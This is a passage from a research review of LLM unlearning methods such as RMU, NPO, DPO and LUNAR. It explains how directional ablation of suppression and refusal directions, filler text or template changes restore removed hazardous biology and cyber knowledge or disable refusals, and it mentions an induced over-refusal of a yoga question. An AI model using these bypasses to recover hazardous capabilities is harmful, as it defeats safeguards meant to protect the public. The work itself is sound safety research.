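Arditi and Chughtai tested whether any hazardous knowledge survives in the RMU model. They averaged the difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's over a set of hazardous prompts to estimate one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then removed the component along both directions from the RMU model's activations, a procedure called directional ablation. The activation norms returned roughly to their original values, and the model wrote coherent text again. On WMDP, ablation closed about 71% of the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original in biology, and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the accuracies Li and colleagues report for Zephyr, that would mean roughly 54% accuracy on the biology questions and 35% on the cybersecurity questions.

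Two average directions can't contain the answers to thousands of different questions, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the RMU model. The error term ε must also contain much of the original signal. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) summarises the mechanism as detecting a harmful prompt and then adding a large vector that overwrites the residual stream. "Overwrites" is a little too strong, since so much of the knowledge could be recovered.

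Removing the two directions closed only part of the gap. The model then answered one biology question fluently but denied a fact that the original model had stated correctly. Arditi and Chughtai therefore divide RMU's effect into a shallow part, the added noise, and a deeper part that remains when the noise is removed.

They suggest that the deeper part comes from repurposed neurons. Neurons that fire on hazardous text presumably helped to answer hazardous questions. If training turns a neuron's value vector from v into 10u, ablation deletes the whole vector, and the neuron's old contribution is lost. If training turns v into v + 10u instead, ablation restores almost all of v, so only the first case would count as removal. The researchers' preliminary check of this hypothesis was inconclusive.

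In the concept-vector experiments described earlier, applying RMU to the layers that held the concept vectors left the vectors with an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the originals, so training had changed their directions somewhat without replacing them. But those experiments used other models and everyday concepts, and the neurons that matter for WMDP may have changed more. A simpler possible cause of the remaining gap is that ablation leaves some of the noise in place, because the average direction it removes only approximates what RMU adds to each prompt. If so, less knowledge is gone than the gap suggests.

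### The scale of the vector and the choice of layer

The constant c controls how much the added vector overwhelms the signal. Dang and colleagues varied c on Zephyr with the loss applied at layer 7. As c grew, the activations on forget texts aligned more closely with u, and accuracy on WMDP fell faster and further. Accuracy on MMLU also fell substantially at large values of c.

With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked when the loss was applied at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the norm of the activations on forget texts started below 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, the norm was already above 6.5 and hardly changed.

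Assume again that the signal and u are at right angles. If the signal has length 1, the forget loss starts at 1² + 6.5² = 43.25, and adding 6.5·u lowers it to 1. If the signal has length 30, the loss starts at 942.25, and the same addition lowers it only to 900. To lower it further, the three trained MLPs would have to cancel the signal itself, which differs from token to token. After normalisation, the signal of length 1 keeps about 15% of its strength, while the signal of length 30 keeps about 98%.

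Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target proportional to the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\lVert h_\theta-\beta\,\lVert h_0\rVert\,u\rVert_2^2\big]$$

With β = 5, the target is five times as long as the original activation at every layer. At layers 11 to 31 of Zephyr, this scaling lowered accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than RMU did in biology and 9.6 points more in cybersecurity. At layer 7, it lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by almost two points more than RMU did.

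Norm only partly explains these results. On another model, Yi-6B, Adaptive RMU reduced biology accuracy from 64.8% to about 26% at layers 7 and 9, but only to 63.3% at layer 8, and it had no effect at layer 31. The retain data also matter. When Dang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia articles with harmless texts about biology and computing, Adaptive RMU hardly changed Zephyr's biology accuracy at most layers. At the three layers where biology accuracy fell clearly, MMLU accuracy also fell sharply, to between 29% and 38%. The forget and retain texts shared many words and phrases, so the two losses probably pulled the same neurons in opposite directions.

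Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, approached the choice of layer through gradients. Their measure, the G-effect, is the dot product of two gradients:

$$e=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

𝓡(D) is the model's ordinary prediction loss on data D. A small training step of size η changes this loss by about −η·e, so e should be strongly negative on the forget set, to make predictions worse, and zero or positive on all other data.

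They computed e while using RMU's loss to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They applied the loss at layers 11, 22 and 33 (in their numbering, 33 is the last layer before the unembedding) and set c to 0, 1 or 5. Layer 22 gave the best results and layer 33 the most erratic. Some settings worked against forgetting. In general, unlearning damaged performance on the data the model should keep about as much as on the forget set, with e similarly negative on both.

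Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with Dang and colleagues, who found that RMU works best in early layers. Wang and colleagues measured the forget loss alone, without the retain loss that normally limits the damage, and they used different facts and smaller values of c. The instability at layer 33 plausibly arises because the gradient of the forget loss with respect to an activation h is proportional to h − c·u. When h is large and c is small, training strongly reduces the existing activation, whatever it contains. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that large gaps between the original and target activations cause excessive updates.

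They also tested RMU with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other data, using layer 21 and c = 2. Extraction strength fell from 0.77 to 0 on the ten forgotten authors, but it also fell from 0.83 to 0.13 on the authors the model should have kept. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this kind of imprecision to the random vector, which disturbs every feature of an activation regardless of its relevance, and proposes a more selective target.

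### The attackers that RMU's designers had in mind

Li and colleagues originally concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially. They trained linear classifiers on activations from every layer of the RMU model to pick the right answer to WMDP questions, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a string of text that would jailbreak Yi-34B. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

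Neither test distinguishes removing facts from adding noise. A classifier can find an answer only if the model has computed it, and a model with noisy activations may not compute it even if the facts are still in its weights. Dang and colleagues explain the failed search in a similar way. The search uses gradients to decide which words to change, but the later layers receive nearly c·u whatever the words are, so the gradients are too close to zero to guide it.

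Li and colleagues were more cautious elsewhere in the original paper, conceding that because they had edited only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget texts, and its performance recovered. They considered this attack outside their threat model, the set of attacks a defence is meant to withstand. They had in mind a company that hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it through an interface, so the company can apply RMU after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result.

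One of RMU's developers made the same point in a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's note and welcomed their tests against a wider range of attackers. The developer was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking", the name of a later method that extends RMU to other harms, might describe it better.

The defence is reasonable for a hosted model, where noise that users cannot remove may protect as well as missing knowledge would. It doesn't apply to published weights, for which Li and colleagues suggested unlearning only to prevent misuse of the unmodified model.

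## Suppression directions and how far they resemble refusal

Anyone with a chat model's weights can edit its activations to switch off most of its refusals. So for open models, it matters whether a method like RMU unlearns knowledge or is a robust form of refusal. If it blocks knowledge in the same way refusal does, it protects an open model no better than refusal training.

### One direction behind most refusals

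Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream over each group, at the same layer and token position. The difference between the two averages is a candidate refusal direction:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

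H is the set of harmful instructions, B the set of harmless ones, and h(x) the activation for instruction x. Averaging cancels most of the differences within each group and keeps what separates the two groups. The researchers computed such a vector for every layer and several token positions, then chose the one that best controlled refusals on separate prompts.

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along this direction. With r̂ for r rescaled to length 1,

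$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose activations have only two entries and average (4, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r, the difference between these averages, is (3, 0). Ablating r turns the activation (5, 2) into (0, 2), which preserves whatever the second entry encodes.

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions largely stopped refusing when the direction was ablated at every layer and token. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the Llama-2 models, ablation produced far fewer harmful answers when the prompt included the default system instructions.

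Later work treats the single direction as a simplification. According to *Minionese* (2026), researchers have found families of directions that can each control refusal, and have separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals group separately from those in which the model says it lacks an ability.

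Researchers usually find a suppression direction, like the noise direction in RMU, by comparing the original and unlearned models on the same prompts. This cancels out the topic of the prompts and leaves what unlearning added. They find a refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts in one model, so it may also contain a representation of harmfulness. If ablating a suppression direction doesn't bring back any answers, the knowledge may be gone, or the suppression may not lie along a single direction.

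Unlearning could resemble refusal in several ways. It might use the refusal direction itself, in which case ablating that direction should restore forgotten answers. It might only work in a similar way, with one part of the network detecting a topic and triggering a response that blocks the answer. In the discussion under *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, one of the note's authors described refusal as an implicit classifier in front of a model that keeps its abilities. Or the resemblance might be only in behaviour, if the unlearned model says that it cannot help.

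### Where the block sits in the network

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with refusal training on Zephyr-7B. They used the published RMU model and trained two more, one with NPO plus a retain term and one with DPO, which served as their example of ordinary safety training. They trained the DPO model to prefer a refusal to the correct option on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote from the WMDP texts.

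For each model, the researchers estimated a suppression direction at each layer, removed these directions, and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | Biology, no ablation | Biology, one layer ablated | Biology, all layers ablated | MMLU before and after ablating all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 64.4 | – | – | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 56.7 (layer 7) | 64.7 | 57.1 → 57.3 |
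| NPO | 29.5 | at most 38 | 45.1 | 52.1 → 45.6 |
| DPO | 27.9 | at most 38 | 50.7 | 49.7 → 46.7 |

Ablation restored all the biology accuracy that RMU had removed. On the cybersecurity questions, it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original 42.6%. The earlier test, which used two directions for the whole network, had recovered only part of the lost accuracy in each subject. Most of what looked like deeper unlearning in that test was therefore probably noise that the cruder ablation had left in place.

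RMU's effect is also concentrated in the three layers it edits, 5 to 7. Ablating the directions at only those layers recovered all of the lost accuracy, and ablating them at layer 7 alone recovered 78%.

NPO and DPO have no such bottleneck. Łucki and colleagues tried ablating the direction at five layers, one at a time, spaced from the first to the last. Layer 15 gave the best result, an accuracy of about 38%. That restored at most 24% of the accuracy NPO had removed and 28% of what DPO had removed. Ablating the direction at every layer restored 45% for NPO and 62% for DPO.

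The paper concludes from this that all layers can detect dangerous inputs to some extent. If many layers contribute, ablating the suppression direction at one layer is not enough. Suppose 16 layers each add 1 unit along the direction. Ablating it after the eighth layer removes 8 units, but the remaining layers add another 8. However, the result would look similar if a few layers detected the topic and many later ones responded to their signal. Five layers out of 32 are also too few to support a claim about all of them. It is still plausible that almost any layer can detect dangerous inputs, because a model has to represent what a question is about to answer it, and training on outputs can attach a block to that information at many depths.

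Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO because its lost accuracy was the hardest to restore. But NPO had also lowered MMLU accuracy by six points, and ablation lowered it by another 6.5. In cybersecurity, ablating NPO's directions at all layers reduced MMLU accuracy to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. If these directions only blocked access to knowledge, removing them should not have harmed the model, just as it didn't with RMU. NPO's changes seem to overlap with directions the model needs for everything else, so it is hard to interpret incomplete recovery as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

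### Removing the refusal direction itself

These directions come from comparing two models, so they do not show whether unlearning uses the refusal direction. In 2026, a researcher tested this on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with different methods. For each version, the researcher first had to show that ablating a candidate refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful prompts that were not used to estimate the direction.

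The only version that passed used ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU that aims to withstand later fine-tuning. Ablating its refusal direction reduced refusals from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Ablating a suppression direction, estimated by comparing the model with the original Llama, raised accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9% and closed 61% of the gap. Refusing and forgetting evidently depend on different directions in this model.

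Results from the other five versions were inconclusive. In the standard RMU version, ablation stopped only some of the refusals. The versions made with gradient difference, NPO and an NPO variant produced text too degenerate to measure meaningfully.

An unlearning method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" cut the refusal rate from 98% in the original Llama to 0%. If the same mechanism produced "I don't know" and "I can't help with that", training on one should have strengthened the other. The result fits better with the separate directions that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports, although a general side effect of the training could also explain it.

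### Methods that aim at refusal on purpose

Some researchers have made refusal the goal of unlearning, mainly to avoid gibberish and invented answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, start from a set of reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. These are either harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. They subtract the average activation on the forget set from the average on the reference prompts and train the model to add the difference to every forget-set activation:

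$$h_{\mathrm{target}}(x)=h_0(x)+\big(\bar h_{\mathrm{ref}}-\bar h_F\big)$$

Here h_0 is the original output of one MLP, and the bars mark averages. Training changes only that MLP's value vectors and includes a retain loss that keeps activations on other data in place. LUNAR shifts the original activation, whereas RMU gives every hazardous token the same target. The details of the question should therefore survive under LUNAR, and they do appear in the answers. When asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the unlearned model named both companies and said it could not determine the date.

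Shen and colleagues judge LUNAR by a deviation score that combines word overlap (ROUGE) with the true answers on the forget set and on the retain set:

$$\mathrm{DS}=100\sqrt{\mathrm{ROUGE}_F^2+\left(1-\mathrm{ROUGE}_R\right)^2}$$

On a benchmark of synthetic contracts, where lower scores are better, Llama-2-7B scored 7.8 with LUNAR, 22.8 with DPO and 39.8 with NPO. The retrained reference scored 34.1, far worse than LUNAR, presumably because a score based on word overlap favours refusals over plausible guesses. Shen and colleagues describe the retrained model as openly saying it cannot respond, but in their example it makes up a date.

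When researchers used LUNAR to remove individual facts learned in pretraining, overlap with the forgotten answers fell to zero in all three models tested, whether the reference prompts were harmful requests or questions about imaginary things. Forgetting does not seem to require one particular refusal direction, as long as the later layers turn the new activation into a response that declines to answer.

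Shen and colleagues also reported that reversing the shift or skipping the edited layers recovered few of the forgotten answers. *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, a July 2026 retest, found that LUNAR's edit to Llama-2-7B is close to a single direction and that the forgotten synthetic facts are still in the model. *ASRU* (2026) extends the approach to models that accept images. These models rarely refuse on their own, so ASRU takes its target from the difference between activations on images the model has never seen and those on the forget set.

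Steering forget-set activations towards refusal can make a model refuse requests well outside the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* tested a refusal vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in addition to using a truthfulness vector as a target. One version of the training added the refusal vector to forget-set activations, and the other removed their component along it. The researchers then counted refusals of ordinary instructions and of harmful ones unrelated to WMDP. All figures are percentages.

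| Training on forget-set activations | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.8 | 98.1 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| Add refusal vector | 100.0 | – | 31.8 | 62.5 |
| Add random vector | 4.8 | – | 34.0 | 62.7 |
| Remove refusal vector | – | 1.9 | 38.4 | 55.1 |
| Remove random vector | – | 98.1 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

Adding the refusal vector made the model refuse every harmless request in the test. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains no requests, so the retain loss probably did little to keep the shift from affecting harmless requests. The effects were weaker on Zephyr, where refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.6% to 37.5% and refusals of harmful ones fell from 90.3% to 49.0%.

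Adding a random vector lowered WMDP accuracy almost as much as adding the refusal vector did, but barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Removing the refusal vector also lowered WMDP accuracy, by 20 points, and almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests. A model can lose access to the same knowledge whether its refusals rise, fall or stay the same, which is the clearest evidence that forgetting does not need the refusal direction.

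When the researchers added or removed the truthfulness vector on every input, without training, the model became more or less truthful but did not selectively lose WMDP knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP and MMLU either did not change or fell together. Fine-tuning has to teach the network when to apply a shift, and the resemblance to refusal lies in this conditional part. The researchers acknowledge that the result may be superficial masking.

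### What multiple-choice scores leave out

A model that refused every harmless request, and so was useless as an assistant, lost only 1.3 points on MMLU. MMLU and WMDP are both multiple-choice tests, a format that largely bypasses refusal.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had undergone unlearning. They asked each WMDP question with its four options and again as an open question. Llama often refused the open version but almost never the multiple-choice one. It chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on the others.

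In Llama, the probability of starting a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 on open questions. On multiple-choice questions it stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when posed as open questions. With answer options attached, the similarity was only about 0.035, close to the roughly 0.03 for harmless prompts.

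Most of the drop in refusal came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. With only the question and options, the probability that Llama's reply began with "I", the usual start of its refusals, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to 0.05. So choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though these heads explain only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, the instruction had a similar effect, but the evidence from the refusal direction was weak and disabling the heads did not bring refusal back.

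Ordinary refusal barely lowers a model's WMDP score, so a low score after unlearning usually points to some other change. Łucki and colleagues used DPO to train a model to refuse, and its accuracy fell close to chance. Refusal alone could not have caused this drop, because they scored whichever of the four answer letters was most probable. The training also used multiple-choice questions and treated the correct option as the rejected answer, which directly makes the correct letter less likely.

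The multiple-choice format also limits what the ILU-RMU test can show. Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction hardly changed the probabilities of the answer letters in Llama, which had kept its knowledge. Removing it was therefore unlikely to change the unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP, even if refusal also blocked its answers in conversation. The test shows that refusal does not cause the low score, but open-ended questions would better test whether refusal hides anything else.

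Choosing the correct letter after an intervention is also weak evidence that a model has recovered the knowledge. In the test of the six Llama versions, the researcher read the text that the models generated for questions whose answers had changed after an intervention. The reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of these answers from the RMU model and 47% from the ILU-RMU model. In the rest, the text gave no support for the chosen letter, contradicted it or made no sense.

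Some of this incoherence was there before the intervention. On questions the same models had answered correctly throughout, their reasoning supported 60% to 63% of the answers. Recovered answers were about two-thirds to three-quarters as likely to be supported by reasoning as answers the models had never lost. The samples were small, so these rates are rough, but recovery figures based only on answer letters probably overstate how much usable knowledge returns.

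### Learned refusal or damaged processing?

Łucki and colleagues argue that existing unlearning methods do not differ from safety training, because similar interventions undo both. But this does not show that the two work by the same mechanism, because ablating a direction will undo any change that consists mainly of adding that direction, whether the direction causes a polite refusal or gibberish.

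What triggers the block is better evidence that it is a learned response. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU's disruption depends strongly on particular words and, once started, affects every later token. When they altered the questions so that they no longer triggered the disruption, the RMU model's biology accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. The NPO and DPO models also answered more of the altered questions correctly. The pseudonymous researcher duahaulaplanh found that Gemma-2-2B builds RMU's noise direction from its own features for the forgotten topic.

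The block can even depend on how the prompt is formatted. Chat models receive messages inside a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Łucki and colleagues trained one early DPO model only with this template. It scored 28.7% on the biology questions with the template and 46.8% without it, so the model still had the knowledge and had learned to suppress it when the template was present.

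Łucki and colleagues also identified small sets of weights, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the total, that seemed responsible for the loss of hazardous knowledge. Deleting them raised biology accuracy by at least ten points for all three methods and lowered MMLU by about two points at most. Deleting weights can easily help if some of them block an answer, but it would be unlikely to repair a model whose knowledge had suffered general damage.

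Several methods are better described as damaging the model's output than as making it refuse. The NPO version of Llama wrote incoherent text whatever the input, not only on the forbidden topic. Ablating a suppression direction raised its biology accuracy from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the text remained incoherent. In such a model, a higher score may reflect a change in which answer letter the model ranks highest more than any return of knowledge.

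An RMU model learns to detect a topic and respond by disrupting its own processing. This resembles refusal in that the model reacts to a particular topic, but it doesn't decline to answer, and in the one variant that allowed a clean test, it didn't use the refusal direction. LUNAR and DPO are closer to ordinary refusal because both train the model to decline. The "I don't know" version of Llama is harder to classify. Ablating its suppression direction closed only 19% of the gap, which could mean that more of the knowledge had been removed or that no single direction accounted for the suppression.

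## Measuring how much knowledge remains at each layer

When an intervention fails to restore a forgotten answer, the knowledge may be gone, or the intervention may have missed it. Researchers therefore also search the activations layer by layer. They train probes to extract the answer, use the logit lens to translate an activation directly into words, or patch the unlearned model's activations into the original model to see whether the original can still complete the answer.

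### What a trained probe can learn by itself

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the activation h at one layer. For a question with two options, it computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where p is the probability it gives to the first option. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some questions and test the probe on others.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports results from such probes, trained at every layer of the model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The probes did as well as probes on the original LLaMA-2 on easy trivia questions, and only a little worse on hard ones. They were also more accurate than the original model's own answers. The model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, but the probes may instead have found a shortcut. The wrong options in the easy questions had less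 to do with Harry Potter, so a probe could score well by detecting which option sounded more like the books. Lynch and colleagues also tried probes that look for a suitable direction without using the right answers, and the accuracy of these probes varied a lot from layer to layer.

A probe can also store answers in its own weights. In an addition example from *Reason to Rote* (2025), a probe that only memorised which digit goes with each pair of leading digits, such as 8 for 1 and 7, would be right half the time, whatever the model had computed. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) notes that using simple linear probes makes such memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

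The risk is greater with the probes that Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained to write out whole answers. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output matrix to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the rest. In tests on invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, the probes recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own answers contained, for nearly all of the unlearned models. For example, when asked for the year of a certain party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

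For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, such a probe has roughly 260 million weights, plenty to memorise 320 training answers about TOFU authors. If the split was random, the probe was trained on about 16 of the 20 answers about each author in the test, and names and birthplaces from those answers could reappear in the test answers. Probing a reference model retrained without any of these answers would show how high a probe can score when the model holds no knowledge of them, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control.

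Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, avoid this problem by fitting a probe on several memorised texts and testing it on a different one. The probe can't have learned that text, so it must detect something that memorised texts have in common. This method shows only that the model has memorised a passage, not what the passage contains. They also found that the direction the probe uses is separate from the mechanism that produces the recited text. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

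### When a probe finds nothing

Tests of RMU show that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They probed the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, as Li and colleagues had, and also found nothing meaningful. They concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly.

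*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different internal readout, which scores whether a model recognises an item. In a model trained to conceal what it knew, the score on concealed questions was still 0.85, compared with 0.30 for items the model did not know. RMU lowered the biology score from 0.85 to 0.36 in Qwen2.5-7B, level with the score for unknown items, and from 0.91 to 0.46 in Zephyr. NPO lowered it to 0.38 and 0.51, respectively.

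For Zephyr, at least, other evidence contradicts the conclusion that RMU erased the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues restored all the lost biology accuracy by removing the noise that RMU adds to the activations. Using larger probes, Reisizadeh and colleagues also extracted more biology knowledge from the RMU model than from models unlearned with NPO or its variant SimNPO, although the RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice score of the three. The simpler readouts probably failed because of the noise.

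A probe can also fail because the model doesn't compute the answer on the prompts it receives. Jang and colleagues found this with another unlearning method, ELM (erasure of language memory), which had lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. When unrelated filler text came before the same questions, accuracy rose to 57%, and the probes also found the answers.

They also checked whether the unlearned models could still identify the right option but failed to reply in the required format. Only 37% of the RMU model's replies were a valid letter, and 39% of those were correct. For the other questions, they took whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability, which was correct 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. ELM's replies had the right format about 90% of the time but were no more accurate overall. Formatting therefore doesn't explain the low scores,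 though letter probabilities can't reveal knowledge that noise has kept out of the last layers.

### The logit lens and rotated activations

The logit lens avoids training altogether. It takes the residual stream after layer ℓ, applies the model's final rescaling N and multiplies the result by the output matrix, as if the later layers added nothing:

$$\mathrm{score}_\ell(t)=e_t\cdot N(h_\ell)$$

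If "Ron" gets the highest score at layer 20, the model has already formed the answer there, in a form that can be decoded with its output matrix. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) applied the lens to models with edited facts. "Deleted" answers such as "Spain" were often among the most probable words in the middle layers but not in the last.

Since the lens has no trainable weights, it can't memorise the answer. But it only detects an answer when the activation points in the direction of that answer's vector in the output matrix. Suppose the output vector for "Ron" is (1, 0) and the original activation is (3, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, "Ron" scores 3. If unlearning rotates the activation to (0, 3), the score is 0. A later layer may still add the second entry to the first, giving (3, 3), and the model will then output "Ron". *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and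 Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that an answer may still be decodable from a layer where its score under the lens is low.

Some studies nevertheless treat a low score as proof of removal. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recall of the forget set under the lens fell to 1.5% for English and 1.2% for Hindi, and takes this as confirmation that the knowledge is gone from the model's internal representations. However, a rotation of those representations could produce the same figures without removing the knowledge.

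Information can also lie in a direction that the output matrix ignores. If moving an activation along some direction v adds 5 to the score of every token, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before, so neither the model's output nor the lens can show where along v the activation lies. Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let S be the answer, Z the next token and C the text so far. Suppose that a step of length 1 along v changes the scores by at most ε, apart from a shift common to all tokens. Under some assumptions about noise, the information about S that the output reveals through v is then limited to

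$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where μ_S is the average position along v for each answer. With ε = 0 the output reveals nothing, however clearly the activations separate the answers. This proves that silent outputs and informative activations can coexist, but not that unlearning produces them. The output matrix barely changed in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, so unlearning would have to move the information into directions that the matrix already ignored.

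*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the tuned lens as a refinement of the logit lens. It learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the output matrix. The correction could undo a rotation, but it brings back the risk that the tool supplies part of the answer it is meant to detect. Kim and colleagues transplanted activations into a retrained reference model and tested which lens best identifies the layer from which that model can produce the answer. The plain logit lens did better than the tuned lens and another trained lens. They suspect that the trained lenses predict the answer at layers where the model has not yet determined it.

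### Letting the original model finish the answer

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee et al., May 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). The score needs no training and passes activations through real transformer layers, so rotating the activations does not hide the answer if those layers can handle the rotation.

The score compares the original model, which has learned all the TOFU authors; a retrained reference, which never saw 20 of them; and a model that has unlearned those 20. For each of the 400 questions about those 20 authors, the researchers split the true answer into an opening and its key words. If the opening ends in "in the genre of", for instance, the key words might be "historical fiction". They feed the model the question and the true answer, and record how probable each key token is given everything before it.

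In the baseline stage, they run the original model but replace its residual stream after one layer with that of the retrained reference, at the positions that predict the key tokens. The remaining layers of the original model then finish the computation. If the key words become less probable, the original's activation contained something that the reference's lacks. The drop at layer ℓ, averaged over the T key tokens, is

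$$\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log p(y_t)-\log p_{\mathrm{ret},\ell}(y_t)\Big)$$

Here p is the original model's probability without the patch and p_{ret,ℓ} is its probability with the reference's activation at layer ℓ. Only layers with a drop above 0.05 count as knowledge-encoding layers for that question. This threshold excludes layers where the difference is mostly noise and prevents division by a number close to zero in the next step. In the 16-layer model that Lee and colleagues used, an average of about 11 layers qualified per question. Six questions had no qualifying layer and were excluded.

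They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a second drop, Δ^unl. The erasure ratio of a layer is the second drop as a share of the first, limited to values between 0 and 1:

$$E_\ell=\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta^{\mathrm{unl}}_{\ell}}{\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{\ell}}\right)\right)$$

A ratio of 0 means that the original model can finish the answer from the unlearned activation as well as from its own. A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned activation helps it no more than one from a model that never saw the author. The score for the question is the average over the set K of knowledge-encoding layers, weighted by the baseline drop:

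$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{\ell}\,E_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_{\ell}}$$

Layers where the reference lacks more of the answer therefore count for more. The model's overall score is the mean over all questions.

Lee and colleagues give an example for "historical fiction", listing every second layer of a model trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know".

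| Layer | Drop with reference's activation | Drop with unlearned activation | Erasure ratio | Erasure ratio by logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Multiplying each ratio by its baseline drop gives the unlearned drop, with the negative value at layer 7 set to 0. The unlearned drops sum to 0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436 = 0.862, and the baseline drops sum to 4.249. The score for these five layers is 0.862/4.249 = 0.20, close to the 0.209 that Lee and colleagues report over all qualifying layers. The same kind of average under the logit lens is 0.80.

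At layer 13, the reference's activation cuts the probability of each key token to about 27% of its original value, while the unlearned activation cuts it only to 74%. With the lens, however, "historical fiction" is harder to read from the unlearned activation than from that of a model never trained on the author, with a drop of 2.465 compared with 0.926. Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain this larger drop, which suggests that DPO has distorted the activations. At layer 15, the last one, the two methods agree because only the final rescaling and the output matrix remain, so both perform the same calculation.

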